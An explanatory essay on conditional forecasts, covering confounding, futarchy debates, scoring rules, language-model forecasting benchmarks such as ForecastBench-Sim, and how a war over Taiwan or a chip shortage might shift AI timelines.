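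If someone caused a war regardless of how AI was developing, the two worlds would remain equally likely, and the chance of the milestone would be the average of 60% and 20%, or 40%. If someone reliably prevented war, it would be the average of 90% and 30%, or 60%. War therefore lowers the chance of the milestone by 20 points. The gap between the paired answers is less than half as large because news of a war is also evidence that AI is developing fast. Three quarters of the futures with a war are fast, compared with 44% of the peaceful ones.

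The gap between the paired answers can even have the wrong sign. If the chance of war in the fast world were 50% instead of 30%, the answers would be 53% with war and 51% without. A reader might conclude that war helps AI progress, although war still cuts the chance of the AI outcome by a third in both worlds.

The paired answers are correct as forecasts. War has a 20% chance, so the overall forecast is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 56.25% = 55%, which is correct. But the paired answers are misleading when used to judge an action. A government that could remove all risk of war would raise the chance of the milestone from 55% to 60%, while someone relying on the paired answers would expect a rise to only 56.25%.

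Statisticians call a common cause such as the pace of AI a confounder. The condition can also be a result of the outcome. In Dynomight's treaty example, rising emissions might alarm voters, who then demand a treaty, so emissions would be higher in futures with a treaty even if the treaty had no effect. A condition can still be a useful warning sign without causing the outcome, and neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute requires a causal link. Metaculus suggests pairs in which one factor drives both events, and McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causes.

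### The dispute over markets as advisers

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to choose between actions, and later called the use of such markets in government "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and the government would adopt whichever policy traders expected to achieve them best. A company's board could compare the share price traders expect if it dismisses the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Anyone who knows something relevant can profit by correcting these prices, so the prices should reflect more knowledge than the board has.

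*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) objects that such prices reveal associations, not effects. Suppose traders think the chief executive is slightly below average, but have heard that the head of the board may hate him enough to ruin the company. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour is true, so traders would expect a lower share price after it, even though the dismissal itself would raise the price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point in 2015.

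Dynomight uses two coins to show that the problem can remain even when the organiser promises to follow the market, leaving traders no hidden motives to guess at. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 a share for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win; otherwise, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

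A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this market and promised to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. The price soon rose to about 90%, which roughly fits the argument. If traders expect the market to choose wrongly 5% of the time despite the announcement, a share in coin B is worth (0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 96 cents. At a 14% error rate, it is worth 90 cents.

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule solves the problem if bets are void whenever the price ends below a set level. Two traders may agree about every case in which the bets stand but disagree about the cases in which they are void. They then expect the same payout and offer the same price, even though they disagree about how likely the outcome is.

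In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the coin prices were badly biased but attributed the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information appears, and someone then decides. He had warned of this since 1999 and advised announcing each decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. Dynomight acknowledged that the coin market's prices were right by the close, but described a version with a random closing date in which the bias would last until the end. Hanson replied that if the date is uncertain, the market can include a separate decision for each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

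The Manifold newsletter compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real abuse that doesn't discredit elections altogether. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors contest in which the highest-priced option determined Manifold's moves. Manifold won 4–3, though the newsletter expresses doubt that the result is much evidence about government.

Dynomight is right that a conditional price doesn't necessarily measure a causal effect, and Hanson's replies don't refute this. When Dynomight asked whether prices converge on the causal probability, Hanson answered that they converge on the most profitable estimate. But Hanson is right that an organisation can remove much of the bias if it controls the timing and shares what it knows. Forecasters of wars and pandemics don't have that control, so they need Dynomight's warning more than a company board does.

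### When the two readings agree

Hanson explains in *Decision Selection Bias* that the conditional forecast and the effect differ only if the decision depends on information that the prices lack. In the war example, leaders respond to the pace of AI, which forecasters don't know. If forecasters learned that AI was developing fast, they would answer 60% with war and 90% without, and that gap is the true effect in the fast world. If war had the same 20% chance in both worlds, the paired answers would be 40% and 60%, and the gap between them would also be right.

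A decision-maker can guarantee such independence by choosing at random. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, all bets are void and the decision-maker does as they like. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip settles the decision. Traders then have to estimate the decision's effect, because their bets count only when the choice is random. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes voiding the bets 99.9% of the time, so the decision-maker would almost always be free to choose. Traders would need prizes a thousand times as large to make their effort worthwhile, and readers objected that this would tie up a lot of money.

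Hanson's less demanding suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. One reader pointed out that traders' bets would have to be conditional on random rejection, since including proposals rejected on their merits would distort the price.

Nobody can randomise a war, but some events are close to random. Hanson has suggested bets that count only if an election is nearly tied, because the winner is then almost a matter of luck. The same method could help with a vote on an AI law. Dynomight warns that a narrow result may have effects of its own, such as riots.

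When no randomness is involved, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reads a conditional forecast as causal only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is close, and it would be hard to reverse. A grant application can meet all four requirements, but a war over Taiwan at some point in the next decade clearly fails the first three. Two further problems are how to reward honest advice about a decision and how to test it in simulated worlds.

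For shocks of that kind, forecasters can ask about the common causes directly. In the example, they would ask for the chance of the milestone with and without war, first in the fast world and then in the slow one. Because the worlds are equally likely, they would then take a simple average of the two worlds' answers for each case. This gives the correct figures, 40% for causing a war and 60% for preventing one. Dynomight distrusts this approach because it works only if the questions cover everything that influences both the shock and the outcome, and nothing that the shock changes. If a war does its damage by stopping chip production, for example, comparing futures with the same chip supply would hide most of the harm.

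## Scoring conditional forecasts

Only one of the two forecasts in a conditional pair can be checked against a result, because a war either breaks out or doesn't. The usual rule scores the forecast whose condition came true and cancels the other. Forecasters then do best by reporting what they believe, but they gain very little from a good forecast about a rare shock. The rule can also fail completely if the forecasts influence which condition comes true.

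### Cancelling the forecast when the condition fails

The rule goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities through bets. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti treated the probability of an outcome given a condition as the fair price of a contract that becomes void if the condition fails. But because an opponent chose whether to buy or sell the contract, people could gain by guessing what the opponent believed. Someone who puts the chance of a recession after a war at 60%, and knows that the opponent puts it at 90%, would do better to name a price of 80% than 60%, because the opponent would still buy.

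De Finetti therefore proposed a penalty that needs no opponent, the squared error now known as the Brier score, which counts only if the condition occurs. The forecaster's expected penalty is then

P(condition) × expected penalty if the condition occurs.

As long as the forecast can't change the first factor, the forecaster minimises the product by minimising the second, which means reporting their true belief.

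A condition's low probability also shrinks the reward for forecasting accurately under it. Suppose a condition has a 5% chance of occurring, and a forecaster gives an outcome a 90% chance under that condition when the right figure is 60%. If the condition occurs, the mistake adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score. Before anyone knows whether it will occur, the expected increase is only 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. Correcting an equally large error in the no-shock forecast would improve the expected score 19 times as much, so a forecaster has little reason to spend a spare hour on the shock.

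Results are also scarce, since only about 20 of 400 such questions will count. That is enough to expose a mistake as large as this one, because a forecaster who always says 90% would beat one who correctly says 60% only about 5% of the time. But a forecaster who says 70% would win about 25% of the time and tie another 17%. These figures assume that the questions have separate conditions. If all 400 depend on the same war over Taiwan, there is a 95% chance that none will count. An organiser can multiply the penalties by 20 to restore the average reward, but this doesn't produce more results.

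Deadlines can also cause a problem, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If a website averaged each forecaster's scores up to the moment of resolution, people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. In its example of an employee who might lose their job, an honest forecaster would average 36 points without the zeros, and one who starts at 99% would average 68. With the zeros, the honest forecaster averages 56 points and the other forecaster averages 48.

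### Scoring the shock and the outcome together

A forecaster who is responsible only for conditional forecasts never has to estimate how likely the shock is. An organiser can fix this by asking for a probability for every combination of shock and outcome and applying the log score. Because the probability of a combination is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(war and milestone) = ln P(war) + ln P(milestone | war).

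The last term is the score under the called-off rule. If war has a 20% chance, and the milestone has a 30% chance with war and a 60% chance without it, the scores are as follows.

| What happens | Probability | Total score | Score for the war forecast | Score for the conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, milestone | 6% | −2.81 | −1.61 | −1.20 |
| War, no milestone | 14% | −1.97 | −1.61 | −0.36 |
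| No war, milestone | 48% | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| No war, no milestone | 32% | −1.14 | −0.22 | −0.92 |

This division makes it harder to use an outside shock as an excuse. If war breaks out, a forecaster who had given it a 5% chance scores −3.00 for that part, however well they understand AI. A reader can also see whether a forecaster with a poor total misjudged the war or its consequences.

The Brier score doesn't divide in this way. If an organiser adds up the squared errors for all four combinations, mistakes about what follows a rare condition are penalised even less. Saying 90% instead of 60% about what follows a shock with a 5% chance would add 2 × (0.05 × 0.3)² = 0.00045 to the expected penalty, a tenth of what it would add under the called-off rule.

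### When the forecast affects the decision

An expert can get a better score by lying when someone uses the forecasts to choose what to do. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision-maker who asks an expert how likely each action is to succeed and always takes the one with the highest figure. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) adapt an example from that study in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker chooses A and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.25, because an even chance is the hardest to predict. If the expert says that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.19. The expert isn't penalized for the false forecast because nobody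 tries A.

With a single expert, the decision-maker can remove the incentive to lie by adding a one-point bonus if the chosen action succeeds. If q is the probability the expert gave for that action, the score becomes 2q − q² after a success and −q² after a failure. An honest expert then expects a score of 0.25 if the decision-maker chooses A and 0.06 if they choose B, so the expert no longer gains by lying about A.

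*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) derives this rule, which comes from Othman and Sandholm, as one case of a general formula. It also explains that if the decision-maker always takes the best action, no rule can give the expert a positive reason to be accurate about the others. If action B is not the best, an expert who says 10% for it has the same expected score as one who correctly says 25%. A government therefore could not rely on the expert's forecasts to learn how much worse its second choice would have been.

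The bonus also fails in a market, where traders earn money by improving on the current price. In another of Othman and Sandholm's examples, one action is priced at an 80% chance of success and another at 30%. A trader agrees with the 80% but thinks the 30% should be 75%. Correcting it to 75% earns nothing, because the decision-maker still takes the first action and cancels all bets on the second. If the trader raises it to 81% instead, the decision-maker takes the second action and the trader expects a profit. Later traders with the same beliefs gain nothing by correcting the 81%, so the price can stay there. This problem is separate from the confounding that Dynomight and Hanson argued about, since it arises even if traders know each action's effect.

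### Random choices and shares in the result

If every action has some chance of being chosen, the expert can't safely lie about any of them. Chen and Kash prove that in this case there is always a scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty. The decision-maker announces each action's chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen action by its chance.

Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert's expected Brier score is

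0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.19 / 0.05) = 0.44.

The chances cancel out, as if the decision-maker had tested both actions. The expert who says 20% for A now expects a score of 0.53. Changing the decision no longer helps the expert, because each forecast carries the same weight whichever action is more likely.

Choosing actions at random can make a market worse if forecasts aren't scored correctly. Chen and Kash describe a market in which each action is chosen with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. A trader who agrees with prices of 80% and 70% for two actions would still gain by moving both to 75%, which hides the difference the decision-maker wanted to know about. Oesterheld and Conitzer report in *Decision Scoring Rules* that later work by Chen, Kash and others showed that scores must be divided by the chance of choosing the action, and that this work has led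 to markets that function much like ordinary prediction markets.

The method has two drawbacks. If an action has a 5% chance of being selected, the largest possible Brier penalty rises from 1 to 20. The decision-maker must also carry out the action that looks worse if the draw selects it. A government might accept this for small research grants but not for export controls on chips.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore ask what a firm can learn if it always follows the expert's recommendation. Scoring the expert only on accuracy would lead the expert to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to end badly. In their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

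They prove that any rule that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a whole share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the price per share rises steadily from zero to $1 as the expert buys up to one share. An expert who thinks the project has a 60% chance of success will buy 0.6 of a share for 18 cents, and the size of the purchase reveals the 60%. The expert's profit is exactly half of the score with the one-point bonus, so that rule was also a way of selling shares.

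The expert's choice of shares reveals only the average value of the recommended action. The firm can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as how widely results might vary or how likely a particular outcome is. This seriously limits the method's use in policy, because a government will often want to know the chance of a disaster as well as the average result. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that with several experts, none can be allowed to profit if the project fails, and that even experts with nothing useful to add expect some payment.

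### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also influence people who didn't ask for it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In their simplified version, the government acts if the forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many cases, and its action always works. No probability is correct in this version, because a high forecast such as 90% is followed by few cases and a low one such as 10% is followed by many.

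A conditional forecast can stay correct even if it changes whether its condition is met, provided it affects the outcome in no other way. A forecast of few cases with distancing and many without is correct whatever the government does. But a forecast that a war over Taiwan would halt AI progress might persuade companies to build chip factories elsewhere. If war came anyway, it would do less harm than forecast, even though the condition was met.

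Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit a correct conditional forecast even when one exists, because forecasters can still gain by steering people towards the case that is easier to predict. In their example, a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there, send drivers to another road, and be scored on that one.

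They propose two ways around this. If the person using the forecast always takes the action that looks best, the forecaster can receive a score equal to that person's benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the gap in expected benefit between the best action and the next best, so that the forecaster can't gain by causing a worse choice. In the example with actions A and B, if success is worth 1 point, the gap is 0.25 points, so an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2 points would be safe. But the organiser has to know the minimum size of the gap beforehand, which requires some knowledge of the answer.

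The other method removes the advantage of easy cases by estimating how unpredictable each case was and subtracting that from the penalty. For n similar yes-or-no outcomes, of which a share s are yes, the penalty for a forecast f is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

If the forecaster said 90% and 6 of 10 towns had many cases, the penalty is 0.09 − 0.24/9 = 0.063. Over many repetitions, the penalty averages to the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, so chance variation in the outcomes doesn't raise the average. But the formula needs at least two outcomes under the same condition. Towns with the same Covid-19 rules can provide these, but a war over Taiwan would happen at most once.

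### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions resolve too late to motivate forecasters, and questions about what would have happened under a different policy never resolve. For both kinds, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to look for the truth too.

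Rewarding forecasters for agreeing doesn't guarantee that they will put in effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because no forecaster could gain by answering differently from the other two. If the others know that at least one of the three will always do the work, and believe that careful work leads to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

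In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 deaths, less than four weeks ahead. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to actual outcomes, and another on how close they were to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where zero is the control group's mean and lower is better.

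| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse when the researchers also counted the upper and lower parts of each forecast (p = 0.03), which are the parts shocks affect most. The test also covered only a few weeks, when forecasters had good recent data and could expect the superforecasters to be nearly right.

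The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how much each of 13 policies or policy combinations would change that number. They were told to assume that each policy began at once, with all else equal, so the questions were about the effects of interventions. The teams ranked the policies in similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

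The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. Other forecasts at the time made similar errors for 2020, so reciprocal scoring may not be the cause. Still, the close agreement between the teams did not prevent a large shared error. The policy estimates are harder to judge. Later studies agreed that banning large gatherings had little effect, but several found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

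Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another team's forecast can discourage them from allowing for a shock. If the other team forgets about war and gives a milestone a 60% chance, a forecaster who believes the overall chance is 54% will score worse by saying so. Someone with secret intelligence about an invasion would also have to ignore it if the other team was unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This doesn't help with information that nobody on the other team can get. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters (37%) said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

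### Checking that forecasts agree with each other

Some mistakes are visible before any question resolves. If a forecaster gives war a 20% chance, the milestone a 50% chance if war breaks out, and both together a 30% chance, at least one figure is wrong, because both together can't be more likely than war alone. De Finetti showed that for any contradictory set of forecasts, there is a consistent set that gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues extend the result to conditional forecasts and many other scoring rules. In this example, one better set is 30% for war, 60% for the milestone if war breaks out, and 18% for both.

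| What happens | Total Brier score for 20%, 50%, 30% | Total Brier score for 30%, 60%, 18% |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| War, milestone | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| War, no milestone | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the same idea to test AI models. They treat a model's probabilities as prices at which anyone can bet and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If a model says that an event has probability f, and separately says that it has probability g of not happening, the guaranteed profit is

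−2 ln[√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)].

The profit is zero if f and g add up to 100%. The model fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, and answers of 60% and 50% just reach that threshold. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 5% and 99% add up to only 104%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.016. This strictness is useful for rare shocks, where a difference of a few percentage points can be a large proportional error.

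Such checks give an immediate answer, even for questions about 2100, but they can't show that a forecast is right. A model that gives every war a zero chance, and gives the milestone the same probability with or without one, is consistent. So is a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite. A failed check shows that something is wrong but not which figure to change.

### Replaying a game with and without the change

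In a simulated world, both branches of a conditional forecast can resolve. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models in such a world, using Freeciv, a turn-based strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer players run rival civilisations that found cities, develop technology, collect gold and fight wars. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with tables, histories and maps. The forecaster then predicts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270.

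The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 games. For each quantity, the model states five points of its predicted distribution. One is the 10th percentile, the value for which the model assigns a 10% chance that the outcome will be lower. Separate questions about facts already in the report check that the models can read it. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely answered almost all of these correctly.

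Predicting the future was much harder. The nine models' average Brier score on the yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. At that longest horizon, the models, mostly from 2025, did worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on ForecastBench, a test with real-world questions, but the correlation was only 0.43.

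To test conditional forecasts, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and let the game continue. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold. Because the researchers impose the change, the forecasts are about interventions and are free of confounding. Every forecast can also be checked against a result, even if its condition would be rare in ordinary play.

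Each model made two forecasts for each change, one without being told about it and one after being told, and both were scored against the altered game. All nine models did better on average when told about the change, so they made some use of the information. The improvement was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" was enough to alter the forecasts. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real condition, a switch to a republic, it scored 0.360. This suggests that the model responded to the condition's content and not just its wording. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, so the response was not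 a sign of good causal reasoning.

The results for gold reserves are the most relevant to outside shocks. If a model's ranges are right, 10% of outcomes should fall below its 10th percentile. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about 50% did so at turns 240 and 270, which means the model's 10th percentile was close to the actual median. Wars and other disruptions may explain part of this, but when half of all outcomes are that low, the forecasts are wrong about the ordinary course of the game as well as the risk of disaster, so widening the lower end of the range would not be enough.

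The benchmark is still a demonstration in several respects. It tests causal reasoning narrowly, with two small changes to a game, and its thousands of questions are far from independent because they come from only 11 games. Each forecast is scored against a single continuation of the game, so luck affects the result. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs. The benchmark also lacks a good human comparison yet. Ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were about as accurate as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

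Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow simple programs, while real governments learn from each other and invent new policies, so a model that predicts the game well might not predict real governments well. Because the researchers decide when to impose a change, these replays test forecasts of what would follow a shock, but not forecasts of how likely the shock is.

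## AI timelines in the event of war or a supply shock

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated both the chance of a severe war and the chance that it would derail AI progress, but few other AI forecasters give either figure. Forecasters usually extend trends in computing power, research staff and AI ability, and a war over Taiwan could interrupt all three.

### What the main forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to check because the group publishes its model's output and its own adjustments separately. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) projects the leading company's computing power and workforce, then estimates how much AI will speed up AI research. It allows growth to slow as limits on chip production, investment and energy gradually tighten, but the post describing the model does not discuss a sudden loss of chips.

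Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved the model's median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were that the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and that AI might run short of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050. Neither gave war as a reason. Lifland based the size of his allowance for unknown mistakes on the failings of the group's previous model, which are not evidence about the risk of a blockade.

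The stated conditions don't make clear whether the forecasts cover a war or supply shock either. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption might still hold if a blockade cut off chips, because companies might be going as fast as was feasible with the chips they had. The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war fought for other reasons would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, so read literally, the forecasts cover such a war, but the forecasters may not have intended this.

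The group's forecast dates have changed a lot in a year. Besides the automated coder, it forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the best human research team, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
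| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives chances of 35% to 65% that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The latest jump came mainly from a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

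To account for METR's new estimate, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched it, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering works for evidence about quantities that the model already simulates. For a war, the forecaster would instead have to cut the chip supply by hand and run the model again. The group's August version already has much of what this requires, because it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power.

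Other forecasts leave out war in different ways. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power it would take to automate all work and how partial automation would speed up research. Its median settings give 2034 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project. Such a model could represent a war only as a change in its inputs, such as investment or the supply of computing power.

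Forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks specialists about outcomes by given dates, should include the risk of war. But readers can't tell from a single percentage how much each forecaster allowed for war, or whether they considered it at all. In December 2025, a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If forecasters had also put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 37%, and thought an invasion would halve the chance of AGI by then, they should have given AGI a 61% chance without an invasion. Asking them for one forecast assuming an invasion and another assuming none would show whether they did.

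### A war that is not about AI

Scenario writers have often imagined a war over Taiwan, usually as a consequence of the AI race. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China invades in late 2026 because its old and smuggled chips aren't enough to keep up with an American company. The tabletop exercises associated with *AI 2027* sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. A war caused by AI progress cannot start long before AI is powerful enough to frighten governments.

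*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay from around the end of 2025, objects that China has older reasons to attack Taiwan that are unrelated to AI. Its armed forces are building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries, and their frequent exercises around the island could quickly turn into a blockade. Some observers think they aim to be ready for war by 2027, the army's centenary. Chinese leaders may also fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken them later, and Xi Jinping, then 72, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. War could therefore come before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

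According to the essay, forecasters may reasonably leave such shocks out of a model, but they should then say so clearly and, if the risk is substantial, estimate it. The essay also recommends separate timelines for a scenario in which war breaks out. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* had raised the possibility that the AGI and war timelines would converge, but AGI was then expected around 2027, so an unrelated war seemed less likely to come first.

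The essay quoted Manifold odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Its author, who claims no expertise on China and had bet on the first market, thought 22% might be a bit high. The odds probably don't cover a blockade. No invasion has happened in the year since, so if the risk was spread evenly over time, the original odds now imply about 12% by the end of 2027 and 30% before 2030. These figures only adjust old prices for the time that has passed, and a trader who has followed events in the strait may have good reason to disagree.

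Both quoted odds work out at roughly 12% a year, while the forecasts of a Chinese attack that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected work out at 3% to 8%. The gap is too wide to ignore, and play-money traders lose little by being wrong, so it makes sense to test annual rates from 3% to 12%. Readers of the essay disagreed even on whether Taiwan can deter an attack. One pointed to its cruise missiles and its past nuclear weapons programme, and another replied that reviving the programme would make war highly probable.

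According to a footnote in the essay, readers who are confident of getting most of the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight. The case for doing so has since become much stronger. One of the November estimates is for a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, which would be nine months away. The chance that war would come first is then about 2% at the low rate and 9% at the high one. For a milestone eight years away, close to the January 2035 median Lifland gave at the start of the year, the chances are 21% and 62%.

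Some forecasters doubt the shorter dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect slow progress usually think it will take much longer to get from a superb AI researcher to an AI that is superb at everything. That step may require data from other fields that AI research can't supply. If so, a superb AI researcher could arrive before any war, but a war could still disrupt progress toward the broader AI in the years that followed.

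The December 2025 model gives some support to this concern. With Lifland's settings, better research judgement alone made each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last in only 38% of simulations. In the others, continued acceleration also required better coding or more chips. A war that began after the first milestone could therefore still delay the later ones.

### From lost chips to slower research

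Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips in 2019. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips outside Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would therefore not stop all production, but it would remove most of the supply, either because of fighting or because ships could not reach the island.

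Existing chips would keep working, so the immediate loss would be the growth that AI companies have come to rely on. How much that matters depends on when the war starts. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the world's AI computing power used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. It projects that growth will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. At today's rate, more than half of all AI computing power is less than a year old. The table shows what share of its expected computing power the world would have after a complete halt in new chips, if growth would otherwise have stayed constant.

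| Normal growth per year | After 20 months without new chips | After three years without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold, as today | 27% | 9% |
| 1.25-fold, as expected by 2031 | 69% | 51% |

A war in 2031 would therefore do much less damage than one next year, even if it destroyed the same factories. The 9% figure is too pessimistic, because growth would have slowed somewhat over those three years anyway and factories elsewhere would have kept producing.

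Estimates of how long the shortage would last differ widely. The Taiwan essay cites one report that gives other manufacturers 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts microprocessor production at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Boston Consulting Group and the association estimated that replacing Taiwan's lost factories would take at least three years and cost about $350 billion. These figures measure different things, since a rival could learn to make equally good chips in 20 months and still need years to make as many. Much of TSMC's advantage also reportedly lies in its engineers' skill and in knowledge that few people have, which money can't replace quickly.

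A chip shortage could also slow progress in AI software, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Software accounts for the majority of progress towards AGI in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations. When the group began to model the computing power used for experiments, its median for a closely related coding milestone shifted later by about a year. Lower projections for computing power and staff added about another year.

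Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments has probably driven much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, the acceleration that led the group to predict earlier dates depends on a growing supply of chips, and a blockade could reverse part of it.

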